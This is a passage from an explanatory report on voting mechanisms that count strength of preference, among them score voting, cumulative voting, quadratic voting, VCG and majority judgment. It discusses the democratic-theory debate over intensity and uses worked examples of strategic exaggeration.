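# Counting strength of preference: score voting, vote budgets, quadratic voting and Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms

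## What does it mean to count strength of preference?

Under majority rule each person casts one vote, and the option with more votes wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* points to many arguments that this is the best and most stable method when a group faces only two options. But a voter who would barely notice the result counts as much as one whose livelihood depends on it, so a lukewarm majority can defeat a minority that cares a great deal. Critics call this the "tyranny of the majority". *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) connects this worry with John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*.

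Economists and political scientists have designed schemes that count strength of preference. Some let voters grade the options. Others give each voter a stock of votes to spread over several questions, or charge for influence in money or an artificial currency. Lawmakers in Colorado and funders of open-source software have tried some of these schemes in practice. The theory behind them comes from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one group decision, and from mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people produce a good collective result. A "mechanism" is a set of such rules, which specify what people may submit, which outcome follows, and who pays what.

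### Direction and intensity

A preference between two outcomes has a direction and an intensity. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) represent both with a single number between −1 and 1. The sign shows whether a person favours a reform or the status quo, and the distance from zero shows how strongly. They say that people closer to either end are more likely to do something about the issue that takes effort, such as turning out to vote or joining a protest.

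A story in Pearce (2021), *Individual and Social Welfare*, shows how much we can miss by counting only which option each person prefers. Four of five kindergarten children prefer x to y and one prefers y to x, so an adult who knows only this would choose x. The adult then learns that the four would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that would kill her under x but that doctors would cure under y. No child's preference has changed direction, but Pearce would immediately switch to y. He concedes that the new information describes the options rather than the children's attitudes, so he changes the story. In the second version, the four shrug, say they guess x would be better, and ask to go back to playing, while the fifth says x would plunge her into a deep personal crisis. Pearce is less sure about this case but still leans towards y.

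Whether a decision can reflect strength of preference depends first on the ballot. An ordinal ballot records only a choice or a ranking, while on a cardinal ballot the voter gives each option a number or grade. The simplest cardinal ballot is the one used in approval voting, where the only grades are "approve" and "don't approve".

With two options, an ordinal ballot shows only which one the voter prefers. A longer ranking shows the order of the options, but not how far apart the voter places them. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century method, nevertheless scores the places as if they were evenly spaced. In a race of four candidates, a first place earns three points, a second place two and a third place one. Amartya Sen, whom Pearce quotes, observed that many options can lie within a small interval, while a wide gap may contain none. A voter who adores A and can barely tell B, C and D apart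 may submit the same ranking as a voter who finds each candidate slightly worse than the one before.

### Five voters and one proposal

In the example used throughout, five people vote on a single proposal. The numbers are what each person gains or loses if the group accepts it instead of rejecting it.

| Voter | Value of acceptance | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | +1 | Yes |
| Ben | +2 | Yes |
| Cy | +3 | Yes |
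| Dee | −4 | No |
| Eli | −5 | No |

The majority accepts the proposal, 3 to 2. *Total value* is the sum of what every voter gains or loses from an outcome, measured on a common scale. (Georgescu and colleagues call the sum of everyone's utility "social welfare".) Acceptance has a total value of 1 + 2 + 3 − 4 − 5 = −3. The *efficient outcome* is the one with the highest total value. Rejection is efficient here because it leaves everyone at 0, for a total of 0, so the majority has chosen the inefficient outcome.

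If the numbers are sums of money, Dee and Eli could pay the other three the 6 those three would forgo under rejection and still be 3 better off than under acceptance. A plain majority vote gives them no way to make that offer. Economists also call an outcome "efficient" in a weaker sense, named after Vilfredo Pareto, if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. As long as no money changes hands, acceptance and rejection are both efficient in this sense, so this sense of the word gives no reason to choose between them.

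A *pivotal voter* is one whose ballot changes the outcome. In the majority vote, Ana, Ben and Cy are each pivotal, because the proposal would have failed if any one of them had voted no. Dee and Eli are not pivotal, because switching either of their votes would only have made it pass by more. Now suppose the group adds up the five numbers and accepts the proposal only if the sum is positive. The proposal fails, but the sum would be +1 without Dee's number and +2 without Eli's, so Dee and Eli are the pivotal voters under this rule.

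In a large electorate, nobody knows in advance whether they will be pivotal, so voters have to guess. *Marginal pivotality* is a voter's estimate of the probability that one more vote will change the outcome. Lalley and Weyl (2014), in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting*, multiply it by the voter's value to find what an extra vote is worth to her. If Eli thinks one more vote has a one in a hundred chance of stopping the proposal, that vote is worth 0.05 to him.

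So far we have assumed that voters report their preferences honestly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes sincere voters, who submit the ballot that best reflects their opinion, from strategic voters, who submit the ballot they expect to get them the best result. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if no voter can ever gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the others do. Majority rule between two options is strategy-proof, since Ana can only hurt herself by voting no. But adding up the reported numbers is not strategy-proof, because if Ana writes +5 instead of +1, the sum rises from −3 to +1 and she gets her proposal.

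When voters respond to one another in this way, theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no voter can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium may be a bad outcome, or even an implausible one. For example, five yes votes form an equilibrium under majority rule because neither Dee nor Eli can overturn a 5–0 result alone.

Voters in a large election don't know one another's values, as five people in a room might. Lalley and Weyl use a *Bayes–Nash equilibrium*, in which each voter knows her own values but only the distribution of the others'. In their model, each voter's value is an independent draw from a distribution that everyone knows. An equilibrium is a rule that assigns a number of votes to every possible value, such that nobody would do better by breaking the rule while everyone else followed it.

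### What the numbers could stand for

So far, this report has used +3 and −5 without saying what they measure. "Intensity" can mean at least three things, and even one person's preference can be strong in one sense and weak in another.

*Felt utility* is how much better or worse a person's life goes, as she experiences it. Pearce calls this "actual utility" and contrasts it with the textbook notion, in which A has higher utility than B just because the person would choose A over B. He thinks felt utility is real but hard to measure. Suppose John's yearly income rises by $10,000. The money changes his life if he earned $1,000 before, but not if he earned $20 million. Pearce would be surprised if John had trouble saying in which case he gained more.

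Choices under risk measure preference more finely. If John is indifferent between getting B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, the standard construction places B halfway between A and C on his scale. Pearce takes such choices as strong hints about how much people care. But Kenneth Arrow, the economist who founded modern social choice theory, argued that one could describe John's behaviour equally well by squaring all the numbers on the scale and saying that he maximises the expected square root of the new ones. The gambles alone would then not show which scale tracks his satisfaction.

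*Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get her preferred outcome. Lalley and Weyl use values of this kind, which are positive for a voter who favours one alternative and negative for a voter who favours the other. Money is a useful measure because everyone knows the unit and is reluctant to part with it. But a given sum means less to a rich person than to a poor one, so willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as strength of preference.

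The third meaning is *importance relative to a person's other concerns*. Cavaillé and colleagues measured this by giving some of their American survey respondents up to 100 credits to spend on ten policy issues. One vote for or against a policy cost 1 credit, two votes cost 4, three cost 9, and ten votes on one issue used up the whole budget. Respondents therefore could not claim to feel strongly about everything, as they could on an ordinary survey scale. But the budget only shows how a person's concerns compare with one another, not with anyone else's. Cavaillé and colleagues themselves ask whether two respondents who each spend 9 credits on the same proposal care about it equally. Someone who feels strongly about all ten issues and someone mildly interested in all ten could well fill in identical forms.

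Eli's −5 might therefore mean that acceptance would make him quite unhappy, that he would pay $5 to prevent it, or that it ranks high among his worries. What he would pay also depends on his wealth, so he could be unhappy but too poor to pay $5, or only slightly annoyed but rich enough to pay it.

Mechanisms measure different kinds of strength, depending on what voters have to give up. A graded ballot measures something like felt utility, relying on voters to report it truthfully. Mechanisms that use money measure willingness to pay. Vote budgets measure relative importance, and so do *voice credits*, an artificial currency that organisers hand out equally and voters use instead of money to buy votes. Two towns with identical residents could therefore reach opposite decisions by choosing different mechanisms for counting intensity, without either town making a mistake.

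### Adding across people

On any of these readings, adding the numbers to get −3 assumes that Eli's 5 and Ana's 1 are in the same unit. If we halve the numbers for Dee and Eli, to −2 and −2.5, the total becomes +1.5 and acceptance becomes the efficient outcome. Dee and Eli still oppose the proposal, and it still matters more to each of them than the issues that mattered less before. The halving changes only how the strength of their preferences compares with that of the other three.

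According to *Efficient allocation with ordinal preference intensities* (2020), gains and losses can be compared between people even if each person's scale has its own zero, as long as any stretching or shrinking applies to everyone by the same factor. Adding up gains and losses therefore requires a common unit, but no agreement about who is better off to begin with.

Economists have long disagreed about whether the common unit even exists. Pearce reports that Arrow and Paul Samuelson held in the 1940s and early 1950s that nothing about a person's utility beyond her ranking of the options had any meaning for welfare economics. John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen were more willing to compare utility between people, and Harsanyi pointed out that we have to make such comparisons in public policy even when we lack the facts to support them. Pearce has a different doubt. He imagines knowing exactly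 what it is like to be Jane, who loves Bach, and what it is like to be her Dalmatian, and he wonders whether any two people would agree on which one they would rather be.

Comparisons of well-being between people are still debated. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, defend them as part of the most promising way around Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem proves that no method of ranking three or more options from voters' rankings alone can meet a set of reasonable-looking conditions. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2020) rejects the claim that social choice requires welfare comparisons on a narrow reading but defends it on a broader one.

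Designers of voting mechanisms mostly stipulate how to compare strength of preference between people. In score voting, the top grade counts the same whoever gives it. In a mechanism that uses money, a dollar counts the same whoever offers it. Mechanisms that use voice credits give everyone the same budget, however much or little they care about the whole agenda. A critic can reject any of these conventions, and with it the resulting sum. A critic can also accept the convention but deny that strong preferences should outweigh weak ones, which is a moral objection rather than one about measurement.

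### The families of mechanism

The mechanisms differ mainly in what a voter must give up to express a strong preference. In *score voting*, she grades each option on a fixed scale, and the option with the highest average wins. She gives up nothing by choosing an extreme grade, as Georgescu and colleagues stress when they compare this method with purchased votes, so she has an incentive to exaggerate. *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility* (2023) traces the problems with cardinal ballots to this incentive wherever the rules forbid payments between voters, as they do in most elections.

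A *vote budget* is a fixed number of votes or points that a voter spreads over several issues or candidates. The best-known form is *cumulative voting*, in which each voter divides, say, ten points among the candidates. The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism* chooses the outcome with the highest total value according to voters' reports, and charges each pivotal voter (one whose report changes the outcome) the loss she causes the others. In *quadratic voting (QV)*, casting v votes on an issue costs v squared in money or voice credits, so five votes cost 25.

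| Family | What the voter submits | What a strong vote costs her | What keeps her honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded ballot | A grade for each option | Nothing | Only her own scruples |
| Vote budget | A division of her fixed stock of votes | Votes she could have used elsewhere, one for one | The sacrifice elsewhere, though piling everything on one item may still pay |
| VCG mechanism | The value of each outcome to her, in money | Nothing, unless she is pivotal; then the loss she causes the others | Her report can change the outcome but not the price of changing it |
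| QV with money | A number of votes, for or against | The square of that number, in money | Each further vote costs more, so she stops when the next one is not worth its price |
| QV with voice credits | Votes for or against on several issues | The square of the votes on each issue, in credits | The same rising price, which she pays in influence over other issues |

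## Should strong preferences count for more than weak ones?

Even a group that could measure exactly how much each member cared would have to decide whether to act on the measurements. The American political scientist Robert Dahl raised this issue, which theorists came to call the intensity problem, in *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956). In his hard case, slightly more than half the voters mildly prefer x, and slightly fewer than half badly want y. *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory* (Kendall and Carey, 1968) quotes Dahl's remark that someone who finds majority rule reasonable when both sides care roughly equally might find it intolerable here. Dahl adds that probably no one would advocate majority rule for every situation.

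According to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of unsigned student notes on the book, Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem, having found that neither judicial review nor the equal representation of states in the US Senate did so. He thought broad agreement on basic values protected American minorities instead. But he was writing before economists had devised VCG mechanisms or quadratic voting. *Voting Squared* (2015) also argues that existing devices, including cumulative voting and judicially protected rights, work poorly, but it proposes quadratic voting as a procedural solution.

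Dahl also said little about the ethics. Douglas Morgan, in a reply to the book, complained of Dahl's "refusal to wrestle with ethical issues". Kendall and Carey observe that he gave no moral reason for abandoning majority rule in the hard case and appealed only to stability.

In Kendall and Carey's example, the Joneses and the Smiths can spend the evening after dinner playing bridge, going to the movies, listening to chamber music or chatting. Three of them don't much care. Mr. Smith is too tired for bridge or a movie, has had chamber music on all afternoon, and badly wants to chat. Some theorists think he should have his way, because that is fairer and less likely to start a quarrel. Kendall and Carey say that preferences should not prevail just because they are intense. They worry that a political system that overrides intense minorities becomes unstable and loses cooperation it needs,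 so each side has to anticipate correctly how the other will react. They doubt that ordinary voters can do this through an election. They have more faith in legislators, who learn how strongly people feel through letters, lunches and cocktails with lobbyists.

This is a reason for prudence, and it does not protect a minority too weak or too polite to withhold its cooperation. Correctly anticipating trouble does not guarantee peace either. Kendall and Carey give the American system an "A+" for anticipation before the Civil War, because John C. Calhoun had warned the Senate in 1850 that the conflict over slavery would end in disunion.

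### Four reasons to count intensity

The utilitarian argument needs four premises:

1. A decision is better the more it benefits people in total.
2. The strength of a person's preference shows, at least roughly, how much she stands to gain or lose.
3. It makes sense to compare one person's gains with another's losses.
4. A group should adopt the voting rule that tends to produce the best decisions.

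If all four hold, a group should prefer a rule that responds to strength of preference, provided that people report it honestly. Majority rule is then a rule of thumb for when nobody has reason to think that the minority cares more. For the minority's total to outweigh the majority's, its members must care more on average by a factor greater than the ratio of the majority's size to the minority's. In the running example, that ratio is 3 to 2, or 1.5, and the two opponents care 2.25 times as much on average (4.5 against 2), so they should win. A minority of 10 per cent would have to care more than nine times as much, so a small group wouldn't win just because its members cared more.

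In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey start from power instead of welfare. They propose that people's power in any decision should be proportional to their *stakes*, meaning how much the available options differ in their effect on a person's interests. Two of their three arguments appeal to equal respect and autonomy. They argue that equal respect requires equal consideration of interests, which a rule does not give if it lets people who are barely concerned outvote people who are deeply concerned. They also argue that if autonomy means a person should decide alone what concerns only her, she should have more say where more of the consequences fall on her.

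Their remaining argument is a theorem. Let I(x) be how well a person's interests fare under option x, and let f be a function that converts this into moral value. If f is concave, an extra unit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. In a choice between x and y, each voter gets votes equal to the size of the difference between f(I(x)) and f(I(y)). If everyone votes for the option that serves her interests better, the winner is always the option with the higher sum of f over all voters. This is because the winning side's votes equal its total gain in f, the losing side's votes equal its total loss, and the winning side has more votes. If f is the square root, for example, a poor person who would fall from 4 to 1 loses 2 − 1 = 1, and a rich person who would rise from 100 to 121 gains 11 − 10 = 1. The two get equal votes, although the rich person's gain is seven times the poor person's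 loss.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that knowing the stakes this precisely would not reveal the best decision or make the vote unnecessary, because stakes measure how much a decision matters to people without showing which option they prefer. A government can know that a new runway matters most to the people living under the flight path without knowing which of them want it for the jobs. They also point out that unequal weights are already common, since every election gives outsiders a weight of zero and towns decide local matters without asking the nation. But they think stakes in a general election are roughly equal, so their principle would keep one person, one vote there. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby also argue for weighting votes, on the ground of personal autonomy, but they think Brighouse and Fleurbaey's criterion faces serious objections and defend a different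 one.

One argument for counting strength of preference is that it would be fairer to permanent minorities over time. People can tolerate losing a vote if they will win others, but when the same 60 per cent outvote the same 40 per cent on every question, the minority's votes never affect anything. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majoritarianism here conflicts with political equality, the value that supposedly supports it. Henry Mayo, a defender of majority rule whom Kendall and Carey quote, held that a lukewarm majority should overrule passionate dissenters. His only defence was that such a situation would hardly arise, though he allowed that it might with "alienated or permanent" minorities. Counting intensity would let a permanent minority win the questions it cares about most, but only if the majority cared less about them. A minority whose opponents are just as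 passionate about everything will go on losing, and needs some other protection.

### Does vote trading already do the job?

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, two founders of the economic study of politics, argued in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) that vote trading, or logrolling, already gives weight to the intensity of preferences. Their models assume direct democracy, in which citizens themselves choose among the alternatives. In the chapter *The Structure of the Models*, they admit that little besides the New England town works this way, but think their analysis extends to almost any political institutions.

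Suppose three farmers each want their own road repaired. Each repair is worth 5 to the farmer who uses the road and costs the other two 1 each. If the repairs are voted on separately, each fails 2 to 1, despite a total value of +3. Yet each farmer would gain 3 if all the roads were repaired. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this the paradox of the referenda. If two of the farmers agree to vote for each other's roads, both repairs pass. Those two farmers gain 4 each, and the third loses 2. Each trader gives up a vote she cares little about to win one she cares a lot about, so strength of preference affects the outcome even though no ballot records it.

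The same trade can also go through when the repairs do more harm than good. If each repair is worth only 3 to the farmer who gets it and costs the other two farmers 2 each, its total value is −1. Two farmers who trade votes still gain 1 each, while the third loses 4. Buchanan and Tullock recognized this problem. In their example of a farming township, majority coalitions overspend on roads because outsiders pay part of the bill. Traders also need to find partners and check that they keep their word, which is feasible in a legislature but nearly impossible among millions of voters with secret ballots. Vote trading shows that democracies already tolerate letting strong preferences count for more, but it ignores how strongly people outside the trade feel.

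### Equal say and May's theorem

Many egalitarians reject unequal voting weights, whatever decisions they would produce, because they think citizens should relate to one another as equals. They object that someone whose vote counts twice as much as another's has more power over their common affairs, and that a society with such weights would look like a hierarchy. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* quotes Niko Kolodny and Elizabeth Anderson, two prominent philosophers of this school, in support of an equal say for everyone, but argues that weights can differ with people's stakes without making anyone an inferior.

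That reply seems right about some schemes and wrong about others. John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people several votes, which would have marked them as superior in every election. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject Mill's scheme too. A rule that applies to everyone is different if it gives the same person more weight on the closure of her own school and less on the closure of somebody else's. People are then equal in their overall influence rather than on each ballot. Money is a harder case, and Ben Laurence and Itai Sher argue that it is difficult for any scheme for buying votes to be legitimate where wealth is unequal.

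Defenders of majority rule can also cite a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952. With two options, majority rule is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie) and meets three conditions. *Anonymity* means that swapping two voters' ballots doesn't change the result. *Neutrality* means that if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. *Positive responsiveness* means that if an option is winning or tied and one voter moves towards it, it wins.

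The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the numbers of yes votes, no votes and abstentions matter. If yes and no have equal numbers and everyone switches sides, the numbers don't change, so the result can't change either. But neutrality requires the result to switch, so it must be a tie. From that tie, positive responsiveness means that a side wins if it gains one supporter, and still wins if it gains more. The side with more votes therefore always wins, as majority rule requires.

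May's theorem doesn't rule out counting intensity, because it covers only rules whose ballots record which option, if either, each voter prefers. If ballots accept numbers, adding them up is also anonymous, neutral and positively responsive, and it rejects the proposal that Ana, Ben and Cy pass by majority vote. The theorem is therefore a reason to use majority rule with ordinal ballots, but not a reason to choose ordinal ballots. Saunders argues in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule* that drawing one ballot at random and following it is both democratic and egalitarian. A 40 per cent minority would then win four votes in ten on average. If Saunders is correct, equality doesn't require majority rule even when ballots are ordinal.

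Majority rule can still be defended as a way of getting the right answer. *Five to Four*, an article about why courts decide by bare majorities, asks whether majority decision is justified because it is right more often or because it is fair. When voters are judging a question of fact or law, strong feeling is poor evidence of the right answer. A judge's strong wish for the defendant to lose gives her colleagues no reason to agree. The arguments for counting intensity apply when voters' interests conflict, and many real votes involve both conflicting interests and questions of fact or law.

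### When feelings outrun stakes

The utilitarian premise most likely to fail is that strength of preference tracks gain and loss, because people can have a large stake in a decision without noticing it and can feel strongly about one that barely affects them. Residents who don't know that a factory is contaminating their water have high stakes and weak feelings. A man obsessed with the colour of a fire station in a town he never visits has strong feelings and almost no stake. If ballots record only feelings, he gets a lot of influence and the residents get little. Brighouse and Fleurbaey write that in typical applications of their principle it "does not suffice to feel strongly" to gain additional power.

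The natural objection is that someone has to judge, and an official who can discount the fanatic's feelings can discount anyone's. What is good for a person also depends partly on what she herself finds important, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey concede. They discuss a case they consider particularly difficult, that of women who support decisions that confirm their own subordination. Overruling these women is disrespectful, but taking their word leaves the injustice in place. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept weighting people by moral competence only through measures that one could defend in public, such as a voting age. The same restriction would be sensible for stakes, because people can check whether someone lives near the runway but not whether she "really" cares about it.

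Another way to deal with the fanatic is to make him give something up for each extra vote. This deters people who exaggerate, but he isn't exaggerating. He can care enough to make the sacrifice without having a legitimate interest in the colour of the fire station.

The problem gets worse when people feel strongly about how others should live. Mill held in *On Liberty* (quoted in Democracy Web's *Majority Rule*) that a community may rightfully exercise power over a member against his will only to prevent harm to others. On that view, onlookers' disgust should not count, because counting it would give them a say over other people's lives. Somebody who wants to count all preferences can answer that the distress is real and that almost any conduct affects others in some way. Brighouse and Fleurbaey again appeal to stakes, arguing that a person's thoughts and movements are hers to control because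 only she has a stake in them, and that her freedom narrows where her acts cause pollution, congestion or injury.

### Politics as education

All of these arguments take people's preferences as they are, which the economist Tyler Cowen thinks is a mistake. In *My thoughts on quadratic voting and politics as education*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he praises quadratic voting as a new idea. But he argues that politics should encourage better and more reasonable preferences and build a lasting consensus, rather than turn current preferences into outcomes. He thinks elections help with this because they are crude enough for people to grasp easily who won and why, and so which values have gained or lost standing.

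Cowen expects leaders to cultivate outrage under a scheme that sells votes. If intense minorities know that they can buy a victory, they have a new way to gain power and a better pitch for recruits and donations. He would rather reward groups that expect to persuade other people, and he points to the Nordic democracies, where he sees social habits that discourage extremism. His complaint also applies to VCG mechanisms.

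Outrage also brings influence under majority rule, since people who care a great deal are more willing to vote and protest, and they can lobby. The useful comparison is therefore between rewarding intensity through lobbying and rewarding it through votes at a published price. Because each additional vote costs a person more under quadratic voting, a movement can also gain votes more cheaply by persuading new people than by working up its existing supporters. These replies weaken Cowen's prediction but don't disprove it. Neither he nor his opponents offer evidence that would settle whether the chance to buy votes would make people angrier over twenty years. Cowen concludes only that he sees no particular reason why quadratic voting should be a good idea.

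### Two minorities and the same law

Cowen notes that Lalley and Weyl illustrate quadratic voting with gay marriage, which an intense minority could buy enough votes to legalise. He favours legalisation, but asks whether they would ever have used the anti-abortion movement as their opening example, since its members also care intensely. The same question can be asked within the debate over marriage.

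Two hypothetical towns have 100 voters each. In the first, the law forbids some couples to marry. Twelve people want to marry and value the right at 10 each, while the other 88 mildly object, at 1 each. In the second, the law already allows these marriages. Twelve people who are not in such marriages want to ban them, with a strength of 10 each. Four people whose marriages would end oppose the ban at 10 each, and the remaining 84 mildly oppose it, at 0.5 each.

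| Rule | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| One equal vote each | Marriages stay illegal, 88 to 12 | Marriages stay legal, 88 to 12 |
| Add up felt intensity | Marriages become legal, 120 to 88 | The ban passes, 120 to 82 |
| Weight votes by stakes, counting disapproval as no stake | Marriages become legal | Marriages stay legal |
| Rights come before any vote | Marriages become legal | Marriages stay legal |

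Majority rule protects the couples in the second town but not in the first, only because of what the majority happens to want in each. Adding up the strength of people's preferences reverses both results. In the second town, it also makes four people's marriages depend on how many strangers object and how strongly. If the four had cared twice as much, the ban would have failed by 122 to 120, but a thirteenth objector would have restored it.

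Weighting by stakes gives the answer that most liberals want in both towns, but only because someone has already decided that disapproval doesn't count as a stake. The twelve objectors will dispute that, and may say that marriage is a public institution and that changing it changes the society their children grow up in. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that what counts as a stake depends on a theory of justice, and the objectors and their opponents disagree about what justice requires. Someone has to settle that disagreement before assigning the weights, so the weighted vote can't settle it.

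When voters report the strength of their own preferences, no official has to judge how much each voter has at stake. But this also means that twelve people who want to marry count the same as twelve who want to stop others from marrying, if they report the same intensity. A town that wants to help the first group without giving the second more power has to decide before the vote that some questions will not go on the ballot.

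## What happens if voters simply grade the options?

The simplest way to find out how much people care is to ask them for a number, as score voting (also called range voting) does. The option with the highest average or total grade wins, and the two rules give the same result if everyone grades every option. In approval voting, the two-grade version, a voter ticks as many options as she likes and the option with the most ticks wins. *STAR voting* ("score then automatic runoff") uses grades of 0 to 5 stars. The two options with the highest totals go into a runoff, where each ballot counts as one full vote for whichever finalist it grades higher.

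Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed a different way of counting, *majority judgment*, in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking* (2007). Voters grade each option with words such as "good" and "poor", and the option with the highest median grade wins. The median is the middle grade when an option's grades are listed from worst to best. With so few grades to choose from, options often share a median. According to Wikipedia's *Majority judgment*, counters break the tie by removing one median grade from each tied option and comparing the new medians, repeating this until they differ.

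### One set of ballots, four winners

Suppose five neighbours grade four uses for an empty plot of land. For the approval count, assume each neighbour ticks every use she grades 3 or higher.

| Use | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Total | Ticks | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| Playground | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
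| Café | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Car park | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 | 4 |

The garden wins under score voting, because two people love it. Under STAR voting, it reaches the runoff but loses to the playground 3 to 2. The café wins under approval voting, since four people find it good enough. The car park wins under majority judgment, although four of the five voters graded the garden above it.

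The playground and the café share a median of 3, so majority judgment breaks the tie for second place by removing one 3 from each. That leaves the playground with 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the café with 0, 3, 3 and 3. With an even number of grades, the lower of the two middle ones counts as the median. The playground's median is now 2 and the café's is still 3, so the café comes second.

### Why exaggeration pays

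All of this assumed honest grades. But voters can exaggerate without penalty, and Ana alone could make the five-voter proposal pass by writing +5 instead of +1. Suppose all five voters may write anything from −5 to +5. With only two outcomes, a more extreme grade for the side a voter favors can never hurt that voter, so each does best to write +5 or −5. The sum is then 5 + 5 + 5 − 5 − 5 = +5, and the proposal passes, as it did by 3 votes to 2 under majority rule. The grades no longer show how strongly anyone feels. Until everyone exaggerates, people who grade honestly also lose influence to people who don't.

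With three or more options, a voter also has to decide which options to exaggerate her support for. Suppose she values X at 10, Y at 6 and Z at 0. One more point for Y gains her 6 if it makes Y win instead of Z, and loses her 4 if it makes Y win instead of X. If p and q are the chances of those two events, the point is worth 6p − 4q. In a large electorate her ballot barely affects p and q, so the tenth point for Y is worth as much as the first. She should therefore give Y the top grade if 6p is larger than 4q, and the bottom grade if it is smaller. Her honest grade of 6 is a best choice only if 6p equals 4q, and then every other grade is just as good.

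Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, turned this into a theorem about voting rules. They call a ballot extremal if it treats some options differently and is not a mixture of other available ballots. On a scale of 0 to 10, a 5 for Y is an even mixture of a 0 and a 10. If a thousand voters all give Y a 5, they add as much to its total as if half gave it a 10 and half gave it a 0. So any equilibrium with intermediate grades has a counterpart in which everyone casts extremal ballots and the likely winners are the same. Two rules are therefore strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots differ only in scale. Score voting with any number of grades has the same extremal ballots as approval voting, so the extra grades make no difference when voters are strategic. The theorem assumes that voters care only about who wins and agree on which races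 are likely to be close.

### Where the line falls

A strategic voter still needs to know which options deserve the top grade. In *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate*, Laslier (2006) models an election in which each tick has a small chance of going unrecorded, so even a clear leader could end up in a tie. As the electorate grows, some ties become far more likely than others, and the most likely tie for any other option is with the expected winner. The voter should therefore approve every option she prefers to the expected winner and reject every option she likes less. She should approve the expected winner itself only if she prefers it to its strongest rival.

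Suppose she ranks five candidates P, Q, R, S, T, in that order, and the polls have R in the lead. If S is second, she approves P, Q and R. If Q is second, she approves only P and Q. Her ballot is sincere in the limited sense that she never has to approve a candidate while rejecting one she likes better. Laslier also proved that if one candidate would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote (a *Condorcet winner*), that candidate wins in equilibrium. The result is then not chaotic, but strategic voters bring back the majority's choice, which graded ballots were supposed to improve on when a minority cares more.

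In a committee, however, a moderate grade can occasionally be a voter's best choice. Nuñez and Laslier describe seven voters who grade three candidates 0, 1 or 2. One voter values the candidates at 0, 6 and 1. Counting every grade except hers for the third candidate, the first candidate has 6 points, the third has 5, and the second has 4, 5 or 6 with equal probability, because another voter is choosing at random. If she gives the third candidate a 0, the first wins in two cases and ties with the second in one, which is worth 1 to her on average. If she gives a 2, the third candidate wins outright, which is also worth 1. A grade of 1 puts the third candidate level with the first and is worth about 1.11. To work this out, she needs to know almost exactly how the other six will vote. According to *Overstating*, extra grades do not much change who can win in small electorates either.

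Laboratory voters seem to work out how to vote strategically under approval voting. Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009), in *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, found that rational-choice theory predicted individual votes very well under approval voting but poorly in two-round elections. They concluded that people vote strategically when the calculation is not too hard. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, simulated elections under eight rules and found approval and range voting among the most vulnerable to strategy. The least vulnerable was the Hare rule, a ranked system in which the weakest candidates are eliminated one by one.

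STAR voting reduces the temptation a little. A voter who gives 5 stars to both of her favourites has no say if they meet in the runoff, so she has a reason to score them differently. She can still give them 5 and 4 and the other candidates 1 or 0. With only two options, the runoff makes STAR voting identical to majority rule, so Dee and Eli would lose 3 to 2 even if everybody graded honestly.

### The case for the median

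Majority judgment is meant to keep the grades but remove the reward for exaggerating, by using each option's median grade. A voter whose grade is already above the median cannot raise it by grading higher. If the garden's two admirers in the table above could write 10 instead of 5, its total would rise from 16 to 26, but its median would stay at 2.

A voter can sometimes raise a median that is above her honest grade, or lower one that is below it. But if she honestly grades X above Y and Y has the higher median, she cannot both raise X's median and lower Y's. She can raise X's median only if her honest grade for X is no higher than that median. Her grade for Y is lower still, so it is already below Y's median, and reducing it further has no effect. In *Election by Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki (2011) accept that no method rules out strategic voting, and claim only that theirs resists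 it best.

They also think, unlike most economists, that a grade measures a candidate's merit rather than a voter's utility. Utility is the voter's satisfaction, which depends on who else is running. Many French socialists detested the conservative president Jacques Chirac, yet were delighted when he crushed the far-right leader Jean-Marie Le Pen in 2002. Their satisfaction with a Chirac victory depended on his opponent, but they could have graded him "acceptable" in either case. Balinski and Laraki compare such grades to those of wine judges and diving juries, which get a shared meaning through use. If voters share such a language, comparing one person's "good" with another's does not require comparing their happiness.

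The median has a drawback for anyone who wants to count intensity, because real intensity has little effect on it for the same reason that exaggeration does. In the five-voter example, the median of +1, +2, +3, −4 and −5 is +1, so the proposal passes. It would still pass if Eli's loss were 500.

### When the median goes wrong

Laslier (2018), in *The strange “Majority Judgment”*, complains that voters who fill in detailed grades will believe the count reflects how strongly they feel, although using the median prevents this. In his example, 50 of 101 voters grade A at 20 and B at 11, another 50 grade A at 9 and B at 0, and the last grades A at 9 and B at 10. A's median is 9 and B's is 10, so B wins, though 100 of the 101 voters prefer A. The result doesn't protect an intense minority either, since the one voter who prefers B does so by a single point.

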